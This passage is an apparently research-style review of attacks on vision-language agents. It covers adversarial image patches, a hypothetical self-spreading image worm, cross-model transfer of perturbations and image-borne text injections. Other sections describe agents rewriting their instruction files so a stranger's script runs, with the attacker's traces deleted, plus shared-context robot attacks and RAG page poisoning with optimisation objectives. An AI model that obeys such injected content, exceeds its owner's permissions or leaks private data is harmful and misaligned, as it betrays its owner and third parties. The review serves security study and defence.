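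With PRAC, agents chose the seller's product 83.7% of the time, compared with 20.7% when the picture was clean. The rate was 61.1% when the picture was optimised for a particular output, and 35.5% when it had "Choose this product" written on it. PRAC used a perturbation budget of 8/255, a third of what MIPs used. On a mock booking site with eight listings, PRAC raised the selection rate from 11.2% to 50.5%.

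PRAC's results probably differ from Chameleon's more because of its goal than its method. A shopping agent is going to choose a product anyway, and PRAC only has to change which one. The harm is smaller than a stolen key, but the attack is much harder to recognise because the user asked the agent to buy something.

Advertisers have a similar opportunity. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested a patch of about 300 × 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of a 720p page, designed to make agents click something the advertiser had chosen. The attack succeeded 98.5% of the time on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, when it ran a Qwen model whose weights the attacker had. However, the method optimises the patch within a screenshot of the full page, so an advertiser whose advert appears on many changing pages would face a harder problem.

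Dai and colleagues also asked 30 people to compare pairs of screenshots, and the participants rarely picked MIRAGE as the malicious one. But the other screenshot in each pair also showed an attack, often a conspicuous one. The study shows that MIRAGE looks less suspicious than a crude pop-up, but it doesn't show whether people would notice it on an ordinary page.

### Tests on commercial agents in 2026

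None of these studies succeeded in commanding a closed commercial agent with a perturbed patch. PRAC came closest to testing this, and the two closed models that Seip and Hein tried chose the seller's product about as often as without the attack. Closed models can still misread a perturbed picture. Zhang and colleagues, who made the misleading medicine photographs, found that a screenshot of any of their pictures could fool reverse image search. Such errors could lead an agent to the wrong product, but they wouldn't make it open a terminal.

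The large tests of frontier agents have mostly used instructions rather than perturbations. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models across tool-use, coding and computer-use tasks. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic says its later model, Mythos 5, had the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark by Gray Swan, a security company.

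Tests have also moved closer to the products people use. *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm LayerX got AI browsers, including ChatGPT Atlas and Comet, to bypass their guardrails. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a three-week Gray Swan bug bounty for prompt injections against production agents.

An attacker who can show an agent readable text may have little reason to use perturbations. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used ordinary-looking pop-ups, such as a request to sign in again, whose buttons led to malicious pages. After they adapted the pop-ups to each defence, the attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, without access to any model's weights. Perturbations are still useful where a site lets strangers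 post pictures but not pop-ups, or where a person may be watching the screen.

### Would one success in a million matter?

Aichberger and colleagues acknowledge that the attack works only if an agent encounters the patch and runs a model the patch was made for. But they argue that if agents become as popular as chatbots, which have hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would still compromise hundreds of computers.

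The arithmetic is correct, but the rate has to cover every user, including those whose agents never see the patch. The experiments measure success only once the patch is on a suitable agent's screen. If one user in 100 has an agent with the right model, one in 1,000 of those agents sees the post, and the patch works one time in ten, the overall rate is one in a million. The first two numbers are guesses, but they aren't absurd, and the third is close to what the MIP method achieved when the patch's position varied.

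So the argument is reasonable for agents built on popular open models. It gives much less reason to worry about closed models, because a patch that never works on a model harms none of its users, however many there are. Ordinary experiments can't settle whether a patch ever works, since a few thousand failures can't distinguish a success rate of zero from one in a million.

The damage would also be uneven, which the average does not show. Agents that use the same model tend to fail on the same picture, so most patches might harm nobody while one that works on a popular agent harms thousands of people.

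The argument is stronger here than for pictures in chats because nobody has to choose the picture or ask a particular question, and a single success can expose a person's files and passwords. An agent that opens the attacker's website also gives the attacker a whole page to use instead of one small region. Aichberger told Scientific American, in *The New Frontier of AI Hacking*, that the page can contain more images that trigger more actions.

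### A worm that nobody has built

A patch could also make an agent share the post that contains it. Other people's agents would see the shared post and share it again, which would make the picture a computer worm. Yarin Gal, one of the paper's authors, described to Scientific American a picture that makes a computer repost it and then send out the user's passwords. The paper calls the mechanism a first demonstration of such a worm, but neither target in its experiments made an agent share anything. According to Scientific American, no MIP attacks were known outside the laboratory.

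Building a malicious image patch (MIP) that makes agents repost it would require more than adding a repost command. A MIP's instructions are fixed when it is made. This works for opening a website, which takes much the same commands on any screen, but the position of a repost button depends on where the post appears. The patch would also have to work at different places in the feed, whereas the Bluesky tests always put it first.

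Compression by the social network is another obstacle, though perhaps a smaller one. Scientific American reports that the hidden commands survived resizing and compression. Seip and Hein found that JPEG compression weakened PRAC considerably, but including compression in the search recovered much of the loss. Reposts usually point to the same stored file, so the picture needn't degrade with each share.

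The worm would keep growing only if each hijacked agent led to the hijacking of more than one other, on average. If the patch works in one viewing out of ten, each repost has to reach more than ten agents that run a vulnerable model and haven't already been hijacked. Few people today are likely to have that many such agents among their followers.

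## Whether one image works against many different models

An attacker who posts an image rarely knows which models will process it, so the number of people the image can harm depends largely on whether its perturbation transfers between models.

Two results from 2026 seem to contradict each other, but they can both be right because the attacks had very different goals. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) perturbed photographs using only open models, and five recent commercial models then described a different picture 66.7% of the time. Chen and colleagues tried two gradient-based transfer attacks on six models, three of them commercial, and neither ever worked.

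### Image jailbreaks rarely carry over

*Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) was the largest early study of this question, covering more than 40 open VLMs. Its images always jailbroke the model they were optimised against, but had little or no effect on any other. Sharing a vision encoder or language model made no difference. An image that jailbroke eight models at once took about as many steps to make as an image for one, but failed on every model outside the group.

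Schaeffer and colleagues found partial transfer only between nearly identical models. One test used four models that started from the same components and differed only in how much extra data they had trained on. An image made for one of them raised the others' scores for harmful and useful answers from about 15% to 40–60%, compared with 87.5% for the attacked model. Optimising an image against eight models closely related to a target usually brought the target's score close to the maximum, but even this failed when the target had gone through an additional training stage. The researchers tried hard to make transferable image jailbreaks and mostly failed, but they don't claim that such jailbreaks are impossible.

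In *Universal Adversarial Attack on Aligned Multimodal LLMs* (February 2025), Rahmatullaev, Druzhinina and colleagues reported more success with a universal image meant to make a model agree to any request. They optimised the image on three open models and tested it on a fourth, leaving out each of the four in turn. The table shows how often each model gave unsafe answers to harmful requests, as judged by a safety classifier. The ranges cover two versions of the attack, one with a single target phrase and one with several.

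| Model | No attack | Image made on the other three | Image made on three models including this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 1.9% | 2.1–2.3% | 32–83% |
| Llama 3.2 | 2.9% | 5.0% | 45–82% |
| Qwen2-VL | 3.4% | 2.1–2.6% | 24–54% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 18.5% | 31–32% | 69–96% |

Rahmatullaev and colleagues' image clearly transferred only to LLaVA, although they present the result as cross-model transfer. It had almost no effect on the three models with stronger refusals. The image weakened LLaVA's refusals, but they were already weak. LLaVA often gave unsafe answers without any attack, and starting its answer with an agreeable phrase, without an image, produced unsafe answers 45.3% of the time, more often than the transferred image did.

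### What the image adds to the Multi-Faceted Attack

The best evidence that image jailbreaks can transfer between models comes from *Multi-Faceted Attack* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The attack succeeded 58.5% of the time across 17 VLMs and 52.8% of the time on the commercial ones. Five people judged each answer, and an attempt counted as a success if most of them thought the answer fulfilled the harmful request.

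It is hard to tell from these figures how much the image contributes, because two of the attack's three parts are text. One is a prompt that presents the harmful request as part of a harmless-looking task, and another targets the content filters that companies put around their models. The third part is an image, perturbed until its features resemble a model's internal representation of a malicious system prompt. Yang and colleagues report that an image made on LLaVA-1.6 reached 44.3% on nine models it wasn't made for, but that figure is also for the combined attack.

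Yang and colleagues also tested the image alone on six open models. It raised the average rate of harmful answers from 17.5% to 59.6%. One of the six, MiniGPT-4, supplied the encoder used to make the image, so its result doesn't count as transfer. Without MiniGPT-4, the average still rose from 14.5% to 53.5%. The increase varied widely between models, with the rate rising from 25% to 85% for mPLUG-Owl2 but only from 10% to 17.5% for Llama 3.2.

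The paper gives no such breakdown for commercial models, so the image may have contributed a lot to the 52.8% or nothing at all. We can't estimate its share by subtraction, because the parts of the attack can interfere with each other. On Qwen-VL-Chat, the image alone succeeded 67.5% of the time, but the full attack succeeded only 35% of the time. Across the six open models, the disguised prompt with no adversarial image averaged 63.3%, slightly more than the image alone.

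Yang and colleagues attribute the transfer to a "monoculture" in which many VLMs represent images in similar ways, so a perturbation that fools one encoder often fools others. This is plausible, and Jain and colleagues note that images made to fool ordinary image classifiers can also fool a VLM's encoder. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that sharing an encoder didn't help their images transfer between models at all.

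The difference probably comes from which parts of the model each team optimised against. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised their images through the whole model, so the search could exploit quirks of the language model or of the small network that connects it to the encoder. Yang and colleagues optimised only through the encoder and the connecting network. A shared encoder is probably a common weakness mainly for attacks that target the encoder itself. Confirming this would require running the same encoder attack on models with matching and non-matching encoders and comparing the image-only results.

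### Making commercial models see a different picture

Attacks on what a model sees transfer much better. The attacker makes one picture's features resemble another's, as in the misleading medicine photographs, and does so for several open encoders at once. In simplified form, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{m=1}^{M} \operatorname{sim}\big(f_m(x+\delta),\, f_m(x_{\text{tar}})\big)$$

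where $x$ is the photograph, $x_{\text{tar}}$ the target picture, $f_m$ the $m$-th encoder and $\operatorname{sim}$ a measure of how alike two sets of features are. Using several encoders makes it harder for the search to rely on a peculiarity of just one.

Jia and colleagues used five open models in their search. They matched the features of parts of the pictures as well as those of the whole, and varied the brightness and colour balance as they searched. In a test on 100 pairs of pictures, the full method had an average success rate of 85.5% on six commercial models. The average fell to 69.2% without matching parts, and to 67.5% without varying brightness and colour.

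On 1,000 pairs, the method's success rate averaged 75.0% across those six models, compared with 58.9% for the best earlier attack and less than 1% for two older ones. In August 2026 the team tested five newer models, and success rates ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Another attack of this kind, in *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026), succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7. *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization* (2026) reports that universal perturbations can also steer commercial models towards a chosen target.

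Jia and colleagues used a fairly generous definition of success. They asked each commercial model to describe both the perturbed photograph and the target picture in at most 25 words. GPT-4o then rated how similar the two descriptions were, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as success. Such a score roughly means that the model identified the target's main subject. The model may still have gotten the details wrong, and the attacker did not control the wording of its description.

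Success rates are much lower with a stricter threshold. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) reports that a similar attack, with the threshold at 0.9, had success rates ranging from 3.3% on GPT-5.2 to 15.0% on a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that reasons before answering. An attacker can probably make a model mistake a dog for a car, but will usually fail to make it describe a particular car in a particular street.

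The averages also don't show how often the same image fools every model. If success on each of the six commercial models were independent, one image would fool all six about 18% of the time. But some pictures are probably easier to disguise than others, which would make the true figure higher. It can't exceed 67.2%, the success rate on the most resistant model.

An image that works against many models matters because people often check one chatbot's answer with another. A buyer who asks two chatbots about a misleading medicine photograph may get the same wrong answer from both and take the agreement as confirmation. Jia and colleagues' tests used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice that of Visual Memory Injection, so a careful buyer might notice something odd about the picture.

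### Forcing an exact command

A perturbation can transfer poorly even between closely related models when the attacker needs exact text. Aichberger and colleagues made their desktop patch for three versions of Llama 3.2 Vision: the 11-billion-parameter model with and without instruction tuning, and the 90-billion-parameter model with it. This took about 74,000 optimisation steps, more than three times as many as for one model. The patch worked at least nine times out of ten on each of the three. It failed on the 90-billion-parameter model without instruction tuning, although it slightly raised the probability of the attacker's command. This result comes from a single patch with a single target.

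Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison, in which they gave each of six models 100 questions about document images and tested attacks with two goals. One goal was to make the model call a specific tool with exactly the right arguments, in the format that software would execute. The other was to make it reveal a specific private detail from its system prompt. The user's question was unrelated to either goal.

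One of the gradient-based attacks, ARE, optimised the image against four versions of CLIP, a widely used public encoder. ARE works only at CLIP's low resolution, which might have caused it to fail. Chen and colleagues therefore also built TransferEns, which optimised full-resolution images against three small open VLMs. Neither attack limited how much the pixels could change. Both scored 0% on every model for both goals, even though two of the targets were larger models from the same families as the ones TransferEns used. This suggests that the failure to transfer isn't confined to closed models.

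Zero successes in 100 attempts doesn't prove that an attack never works, since a true success rate of 3% would produce that result about one time in 20. Chen and colleagues also used these attacks as baselines for their own, and a determined attacker might tune them better. But the attacks did no better when the limit on pixel changes was removed, which is a considerable advantage for an attacker.

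Chen and colleagues also tested a third attack, CoTTA, from *Covert Visual Prompt Injection against Commercial Multimodal Large Language Models* (Ding, Xia and colleagues, 2026). CoTTA was designed to give the attacker more control over wording. Ding and colleagues argue that making one picture's features resemble another's can't reliably produce an exact sentence, so they also add a faint overlay of the target text. CoTTA's success rate was at most 1% for private details and 10% for tool calls. Even the 10% isn't clear evidence that perturbations transfer, because the model may have read the faint letters.

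Ding and colleagues report much more success against commercial models, but they used different tasks and a looser definition of success. They tested captions and answers to questions about pictures, and they counted outputs that only implied what the attacker wanted as successes. Chen and colleagues counted a tool call with even one wrong argument as a failure.

### Does the number of possible outputs explain it?

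Chen and colleagues hypothesize that targeted attacks on VLMs transfer badly because VLMs have so many possible outputs. An image classifier with 1,000 labels has only 1,000 possible answers. A VLM with a vocabulary of $N$ tokens can write $N^L$ different texts of length $L$, which is about $10^{103}$ for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and a length of 20.

This comparison shows that a random change is very unlikely to produce the attacker's text, but it doesn't explain why transfer fails. The number of possible texts is just as large when the attacker has the model's weights, yet the attack can then succeed every time. It is also as large when a model describes a picture, the task where transfer works best. Chen and colleagues' own attack, which puts readable instructions in the image, often made the same models produce exact tool calls.

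Whether one image works against many models depends more on how many different texts count as success, and on how likely the models already are to write one of them. An attack that makes a model say a picture shows a car can succeed with thousands of different descriptions, and the user has already asked for a description. A jailbreak can also succeed with many different answers, and the user wants one of them. An attack that triggers a tool call can succeed with perhaps only one text, and the user's question makes a quite different answer much more likely.

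Errors also build up over a long text, such as the 52-token target of the screenshot patches. If a transferred perturbation gave each correct token a 90% chance, the model would write a 20-token command correctly about 12% of the time and a 52-token one 0.4% of the time. This is a simplification, since a command often becomes easier to continue once the model has started it. But it shows how a perturbation can strongly affect another model and still almost never produce a working command.

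Exact wording can't have been the only obstacle, because ARE and TransferEns still scored zero on private details, where the model only had to include the right detail somewhere in its answer. In that test, the system prompt told the model not to reveal the information, and the user had asked about something else. Chen and colleagues also mention differences in how models split text into tokens, format chats, follow instructions and choose each token.

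An attacker who doesn't need exact wording can partly avoid the problem of poor transfer. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing a fixed sequence of tokens ties an image too closely to the model it was made on. They instead reward answers that are close in meaning to the target, and report that a jailbreak image made on one open model then transfers well to others. If this holds up, the transfer failures of 2024 were partly due to how researchers set the target. The method doesn't help an attacker who wants an agent to run a command, because the command has to be exact.

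### Why close relatives are vulnerable

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation, based on how models represent images internally. Two models can give the same answers while encoding the same information in different ways. Suppose the first computes $f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is its internal representation of the input and $w$ turns this into an output. The second uses the representation $Q^{-1}\phi(x)$ and the weights $Q^{\top}w$, where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. $Q$ cancels out, so the two models always agree.

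A change to the input $x$ therefore affects both models equally. But adding the same change $\delta$ to their internal representations shifts the first model's output by $w \cdot \delta$ and the second's by $w \cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a random rotation or reflection in $H$ dimensions, the best attack on the first model has, on average, about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$ times as large an effect on the second. With 4,096 dimensions, that is about 1.2%. The attack is also as likely to push the second model's output in the wrong direction as in the right one.

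Gupta and colleagues argue that images act on a VLM's language model much like changes to its internal representation, because each VLM has its own connecting network. Their experiments support this. Adversarial text transferred between some of the research models that had resisted image jailbreaks, and in some cases it worked on every request. The attack also transferred when the researchers bypassed the connecting network and directly optimised the features that enter the language model.

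The theory can't fully explain these results, because an image is an input like any other, and Jia and colleagues' perturbed images do transfer. The difference may depend on what the altered features resemble. Any VLM should interpret features like those of a real photograph of a car as "car", because it was trained to recognise cars. An image optimised to produce a tool call may have features unlike those of any real photograph, which only one model's connecting network happens to turn into the right words. This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly across the attacks in this section.

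It also explains why close variants remain at risk. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned one language model on three datasets and compared 13 versions saved during training. The versions' internal representations had an average cosine similarity above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. Attacks on the internal representations of one version consistently transferred to others. Visual Memory Injection also transferred to fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-VL.

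But a common origin doesn't guarantee transfer, as the Llama patch and the extra training stage in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests show. More training tends to weaken transfer. In one of their tests, an image made for a model after one pass through its training data had lost most of its effect by the third pass. Attackers who know which open model a product is built on can partly make up for this by optimising against many public variants at once, the method that worked best in Schaeffer and colleagues' tests.

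## Readable instructions in an image posted to a shared channel

An attacker who can't get a perturbation to produce an exact command can put readable instructions in an image instead. Chen and colleagues did this in their Discord test, where a stranger's image changed the instructions of an assistant running on OpenClaw.

### From a message to a standing instruction

OpenClaw keeps an agent's instructions in text files. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenClaw agents on a live Discord server, describes separate files for the agent's rules, notes about its tools and a profile of its owner. The software puts these files into the model's context on every turn, and the agent can edit them. If the owner asks for shorter answers, the agent can write that down and follow it from then on. But a stranger who gets the agent to edit one of the files can also change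 its later behaviour.

In Chen and colleagues' test, the attacker was an untrusted member of the channel. He posted a picture and a text message, and the agent responded with a tool call that overwrote its file of notes on tools. The new text permitted something the agent was not supposed to do. The software loads this file into the system prompt alongside the owner's rules. When the attacker then asked the agent to download and run a script, the altered file made the request look approved, and the agent complied.

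The attacker can delete his messages after the first step, leaving almost no trace in the channel, but the permission stays in the file.

The owner is the first victim, because the script runs on the owner's server, where the agent may have access to files and passwords. Other members are also at risk, since the agent they use now partly follows the attacker's rules. Chen and colleagues didn't test this, but Shapira and colleagues saw it happen in an attack that didn't use an image. One of their researchers, who didn't own the agent, persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could edit the document at any time and later added a list of banned members. When asked to enforce the list, the agent removed people from the chat server.

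Some standing instructions take effect without another message from the attacker. The security firm HiddenLayer demonstrated this in *Exploring the Security Risks of AI Assistants like OpenClaw*. Text on a web page got OpenClaw to add instructions to its checklist for routine background checks, which run every 30 minutes by default. The agent then silently waited for orders from a server the attacker controlled.

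Chen and colleagues demonstrated one attack on a real OpenClaw agent, using one image and one text message in an isolated environment with invented files. The demonstration shows that the whole sequence can work, but their larger experiments are better evidence of how often an image can trigger the first step.

### Refining the text against the model's answers

Two of these experiments used the same 100 document questions on which transferred perturbations had almost always failed. The attacks again aimed to elicit an exact tool call and a private detail, but the image now contained readable text. The system prompt told the model to use the tool only if the user's request explicitly required it. The target tool calls included transferring money and deleting a code repository. The private details came from invented personal profiles with information such as health conditions.

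The attack works by automated trial and error. In each round, a language model writes 32 versions of the text, and software adds each one to a copy of the document image and gives that copy to the target model with the user's question. A judge model scores each answer from 1 to 10 for how close it came to the attacker's goal. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round, and the search stops after a success or 50 rounds. The attacker may have to pay for up to 1,600 queries per image.

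| Model | Exact tool call | Private detail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 99% |
| Three open models | 85–100% | 82–100% |

Private details were probably easier to get from the commercial models because these models could reveal the details and still answer the user. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 correctly read a value from the document and then added that the nursing licence of the person in the profile had been suspended.

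Such a leak is worse in a group channel than in a private chat because the attacker can read the agent's reply. In a private chat, the reply goes to the honest user, who may already know the information, and the attacker gets nothing unless the agent also sends it elsewhere.

The success rates in the table measure how often the search found a working image within 1,600 tries, not the chance that a single attempt works. With a single unrefined version of the text, the tool-call rates were 6% for GPT-5.5, 4% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 32% for Gemini.

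In principle, the search might only have found lucky accidents. If each try had an independent 0.04% chance of success, 1,600 tries would succeed in

$$1 - (1 - 0.0004)^{1600} \approx 47\%$$

of cases, and the resulting images would almost never work again. But many of the texts did work again. Chen and colleagues added them to other documents and paired them with different questions, and they still produced the tool call in 30% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 56% on Gemini. That is about two-thirds of the original rates.

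The attack also transferred between models, though less well. Images refined against Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 20% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. An attacker who doesn't know which model an assistant uses therefore has a reasonable chance of succeeding if he can try several images without a few failures exposing him.

In a group channel, the attacker can address the assistant himself, so he doesn't have to guess what another user will ask. These tests don't capture that advantage. Hundreds of failed attempts in a public channel would attract attention, but OpenClaw is open-source, so he can practise on his own copy. Chen and colleagues similarly refined their image on a simulated agent before sending it to the real one.

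The attacker's main difficulty is that people can read the text too. When the text nearly blended into the page, the tool-call rate fell to zero on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but only from 85% to 77% on Gemini. Attacking the two more resistant models therefore required text that a person could easily see, although in a busy channel the agent may act on the image before anyone looks at it.

### Does the attacker need an image at all?

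Chen and colleagues also simulated an OpenClaw agent in a Discord channel and tried 100 different ways to make it overwrite its configuration files. The agent's prompts included a warning not to follow instructions in outside content. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent made exactly the right tool call and posted nothing in the channel that might alert people.

Even after 1,600 steps of refinement, text messages alone never worked on GPT-5.5 and worked in 32% of cases on Gemini 3.1 Pro. When the attacker sent a simpler text message with a refined image, the attack worked in 90% of cases on GPT-5.5 and 100% on Gemini 3.1 Pro.

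This is surprising, because models usually follow instructions in images less readily than instructions in text. For this reason, *Render Before Reading* (2026) proposes turning all untrusted text into images as a defence. The attack may have worked because OpenClaw wrapped its warnings around the text messages, while the image reached the model separately. The text message also helped, because it was meant to make what followed look as if it came from the agent's owner. Chen and colleagues didn't test the image without the text message, so their results show that the combination works but not how much the image contributes.

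*LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) tested instructions sent as plain text, without an image. The study connected a real OpenClaw agent to test groups on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, where an unverified member of each group asked it to do five harmful things, such as forwarding a summary of private emails or transferring cryptocurrency. The agent did all five on every platform, with each of the five models tested. Similar instructions sent by email succeeded in only 2–20% of cases, depending on the model.

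Zhao and colleagues traced much of this difference to how OpenClaw labels its inputs. It passed group messages to the model under the role "user", the same label it uses for the owner's messages, but marked email contents as tool results. The model therefore had little basis for telling a stranger in the group from the owner.

It isn't clear why text did so much better here than in Chen and colleagues' simulation. The choice of model can't fully explain the difference, because both studies tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, and text succeeded 100% of the time here but 32% in the simulation. Chen and colleagues' goal was stricter, since the agent had to make one exact change to a file and stay silent. The warnings around group messages may also have differed. But on an installation like the one Zhao and colleagues used, an attacker doesn't need an image.

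The labels probably matter for images too. Chen and colleagues always supplied the image as part of the user's message and didn't test images returned by a tool. They expect the attack to be weaker in tool results because developers train models to give those less authority. If so, posting an image directly to the assistant's channel is more dangerous than leaving it on a web page for the assistant to find.

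Shapira and colleagues report that a researcher uploaded a picture of a corkboard note with instructions for any chatbot reading it to leak data and spread false information, and an agent refused to follow them. But the researcher hadn't refined the note through hundreds of attempts. In Chen and colleagues' tests, ordinary written instructions in images produced the right tool call at most 18% of the time on commercial models, so we would expect a single unrefined attempt to fail.

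### Two robots in one model call

When an assistant handles several people's messages in one context, an instruction in one person's message can affect what it does for the others. *When Prompts Control Robots* (Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi, 2026) studied a similar problem with two simulated robots, Alice and Bob, which had to put food in a fridge. A single call to GPT-4o-mini chose both robots' actions, using a prompt that listed what Alice could see and then what Bob could see.

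The researchers added a false warning to one robot's observations to get the robots to break a mug and an egg. They inserted the warning as text, so the experiment used no image and didn't test whether a robot could read a real sign.

Bob tried to break something in all five runs where only Alice's observations contained the warning. In three of those runs, the robots also finished their task, which would make the attack easy to miss. When the warning was in Bob's observations, Alice never tried to break anything in five runs.

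Nagaraja and colleagues argue that the effect goes one way because the model has already chosen Alice's action by the time it encounters a warning in Bob's observations. This doesn't fit their description of the system, in which the model receives both robots' observations before it writes either action. The model may instead tend to give unusual jobs to whichever robot comes later in the list. When both robots received the warning, Bob averaged 7.2 attempts to break things and Alice averaged 2.4. If the model gives Bob most of this work anyway, he will do it whether the warning is in his observations or Alice's.

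The results are good evidence that harm can spread through a shared call, but five runs per condition are too few to establish how often it does. If Bob were misdirected only 55% of the time, he would be misdirected in all five runs about one time in 20. When the researchers later repeated the condition in which only Alice received the warning, Bob tried to break something in three runs out of five. With three robots, a warning to the first affected each of the others in three runs out of five, and a warning to the last affected neither of the other two.

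In five runs where each robot had its own model call, a warning to Alice no longer led Bob to break anything. However, the robots still shared a memory, which the researchers exploited by rewriting the warning so that breaking the egg seemed to protect the food Bob was handling. In one run out of five, he finished his task and then broke the egg.

A group assistant could similarly keep each member's conversation separate. That should stop one member's message from directly affecting the answers others get, but it wouldn't stop the Discord attack if the conversations still shared instruction files.

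### Images in public code repositories

Many developers may direct their AI tools to the same public code repository, so an image placed there can reach all of them. DeepKeep (2026), a company that sells AI security products, announced such an attack, called InkJect, in July 2026. In one of its tests, a developer asked a model to add a basic information page to a website. Hidden instructions in an image made the model also add a login system with administrator credentials that an attacker could use. This could harm everyone who uses the website, including people who have never used an AI model.

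DeepKeep lists GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 as vulnerable. It says success rates varied but doesn't give them. DeepKeep is a security vendor and published the finding in a press release that also promotes its products, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment with a described method and reported failures. DeepKeep also wrongly says that there has been little more than one academic paper on the subject. Chen and colleagues alone compare their attack with several earlier ones.

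DeepKeep says its instructions can be nearly invisible to people, for example as white text on a white background. Chen and colleagues found that faint text didn't work on GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, but DeepKeep tested different models on different tasks. A developer who asks a model to build something from a repository wants it to use what it finds there, so an extra instruction can look like part of the job. A user who asks for a date on a scanned form gives the model no such reason to act on other text in the image.

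*惡意程式碼不用藏在程式裡，研究：一張圖片就能讓 AI 助理偷走專案機密* (2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site TechNews, reports a similar demonstration. Researchers put instructions for AI coding assistants in a PNG image and showed that it could lead an assistant to steal a project's secrets. The attack relied on assistants scrutinizing images less than code. NVIDIA researchers have shown that instructions can also be given without words, using sequences of symbols and picture puzzles.

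### Have attackers used this outside the laboratory?

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of someone using an image to hijack an assistant in a group chat or shared workspace. Researchers have demonstrated related attacks with text. In June, *Hackers could use poisoned WhatsApp and Slack notifications* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that notifications from these apps could carry instructions to Google's Gemini on another person's Android phone.

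The Indian Express' *How hackers used Meta’s own AI to break into Instagram accounts* (2026) describes the closest confirmed incident. Attackers asked Meta's support chatbot to link other people's Instagram accounts to email addresses they controlled. The chatbot did so without checking who owned the accounts, then let the attackers reset the passwords. The victims included the cosmetics retailer Sephora. Like the Discord attack, this harmed people who weren't part of the conversation, but the attackers made their request directly, without using an image or a group chat.

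Companies have also tried to make lasting changes to other people's assistants. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* reports that Microsoft found 31 companies hiding instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. The instructions were meant to get users' assistants to store the companies in memory.

The lack of confirmed image attacks is only weak evidence that they don't happen. An owner who finds an altered instruction file may not be able to tell what changed it, especially if the attacker has deleted the picture. But attackers may also have had little reason to use images, since refining a picture over hundreds of queries wastes money if a plain request from a stranger works as reliably as it did in Zhao and colleagues' tests.

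## One poisoned page in a shared document store

A stranger's image in a document store may sit unnoticed for months until someone's question makes the software fetch it, whereas an assistant in a group channel processes such an image as soon as it arrives.

Text-based RAG often loses the charts and tables in PDF files, so some systems store a picture of each page instead. A retriever turns every page image and every question into lists of numbers, then fetches the page or pages most similar to the question, which a VLM uses to answer it. In *One Pic is All it Takes*, Shereen, Ristea and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when an attacker adds a single page image to such a store. The attacker can't change the existing pages and doesn't write the questions, but has similar questions and pages to practise on.

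### Getting fetched and then controlling the answer

The added page has to meet two conditions. The system must retrieve it for the questions the attacker targets (the retrieval condition), and the page must then make the VLM give the answer the attacker wants (the generation condition). A page that meets only the first condition can still do some harm. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) points out that a page resembling the question can push out legitimate evidence before the model follows any malicious instruction.

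Shereen and colleagues combine the two conditions in one quantity, which the attacker tries to make as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_R \mathcal{L}_R + \lambda_G \mathcal{L}_G$$

The weights $\lambda_R$ and $\lambda_G$ set how much each condition counts. The experiments used 2 and 1. Let $Q^+$ be the questions the attacker targets, $Q^-$ the questions he wants to leave alone, and $I'$ the added page. The retrieval loss is

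$$\mathcal{L}_R = \sum_{q \in Q^-} S(q, I') \; - \sum_{q \in Q^+} S(q, I')$$

where $S$ is the similarity between a question and the page. The loss falls when the page becomes more similar to the targeted questions and less similar to the others. The generation loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_G = \sum_{q \in Q^+} \mathrm{CE}(q, I', a_q^+) \; + \sum_{q \in Q^-} \mathrm{CE}(q, I', a_q^-)$$

Here CE, the cross-entropy, is small when the VLM is likely to give the stated answer, which is the attacker's answer $a_q^+$ for a targeted question and the correct answer $a_q^-$ for any other. The second sum is meant to keep the VLM's answers to untargeted questions correct even if the system fetches the page for them, so that users notice nothing wrong.

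Suppose a company's staff ask how much they may spend on a hotel, which the attacker wants to falsify, and when the office closes, which he doesn't care about. These similarity scores are invented:

| Page | Hotel question (targeted) | Closing time (untargeted) |
|---|---|---|
| The right page | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Attacker's page before the search | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Attacker's page after the search | 0.78 | 0.15 |

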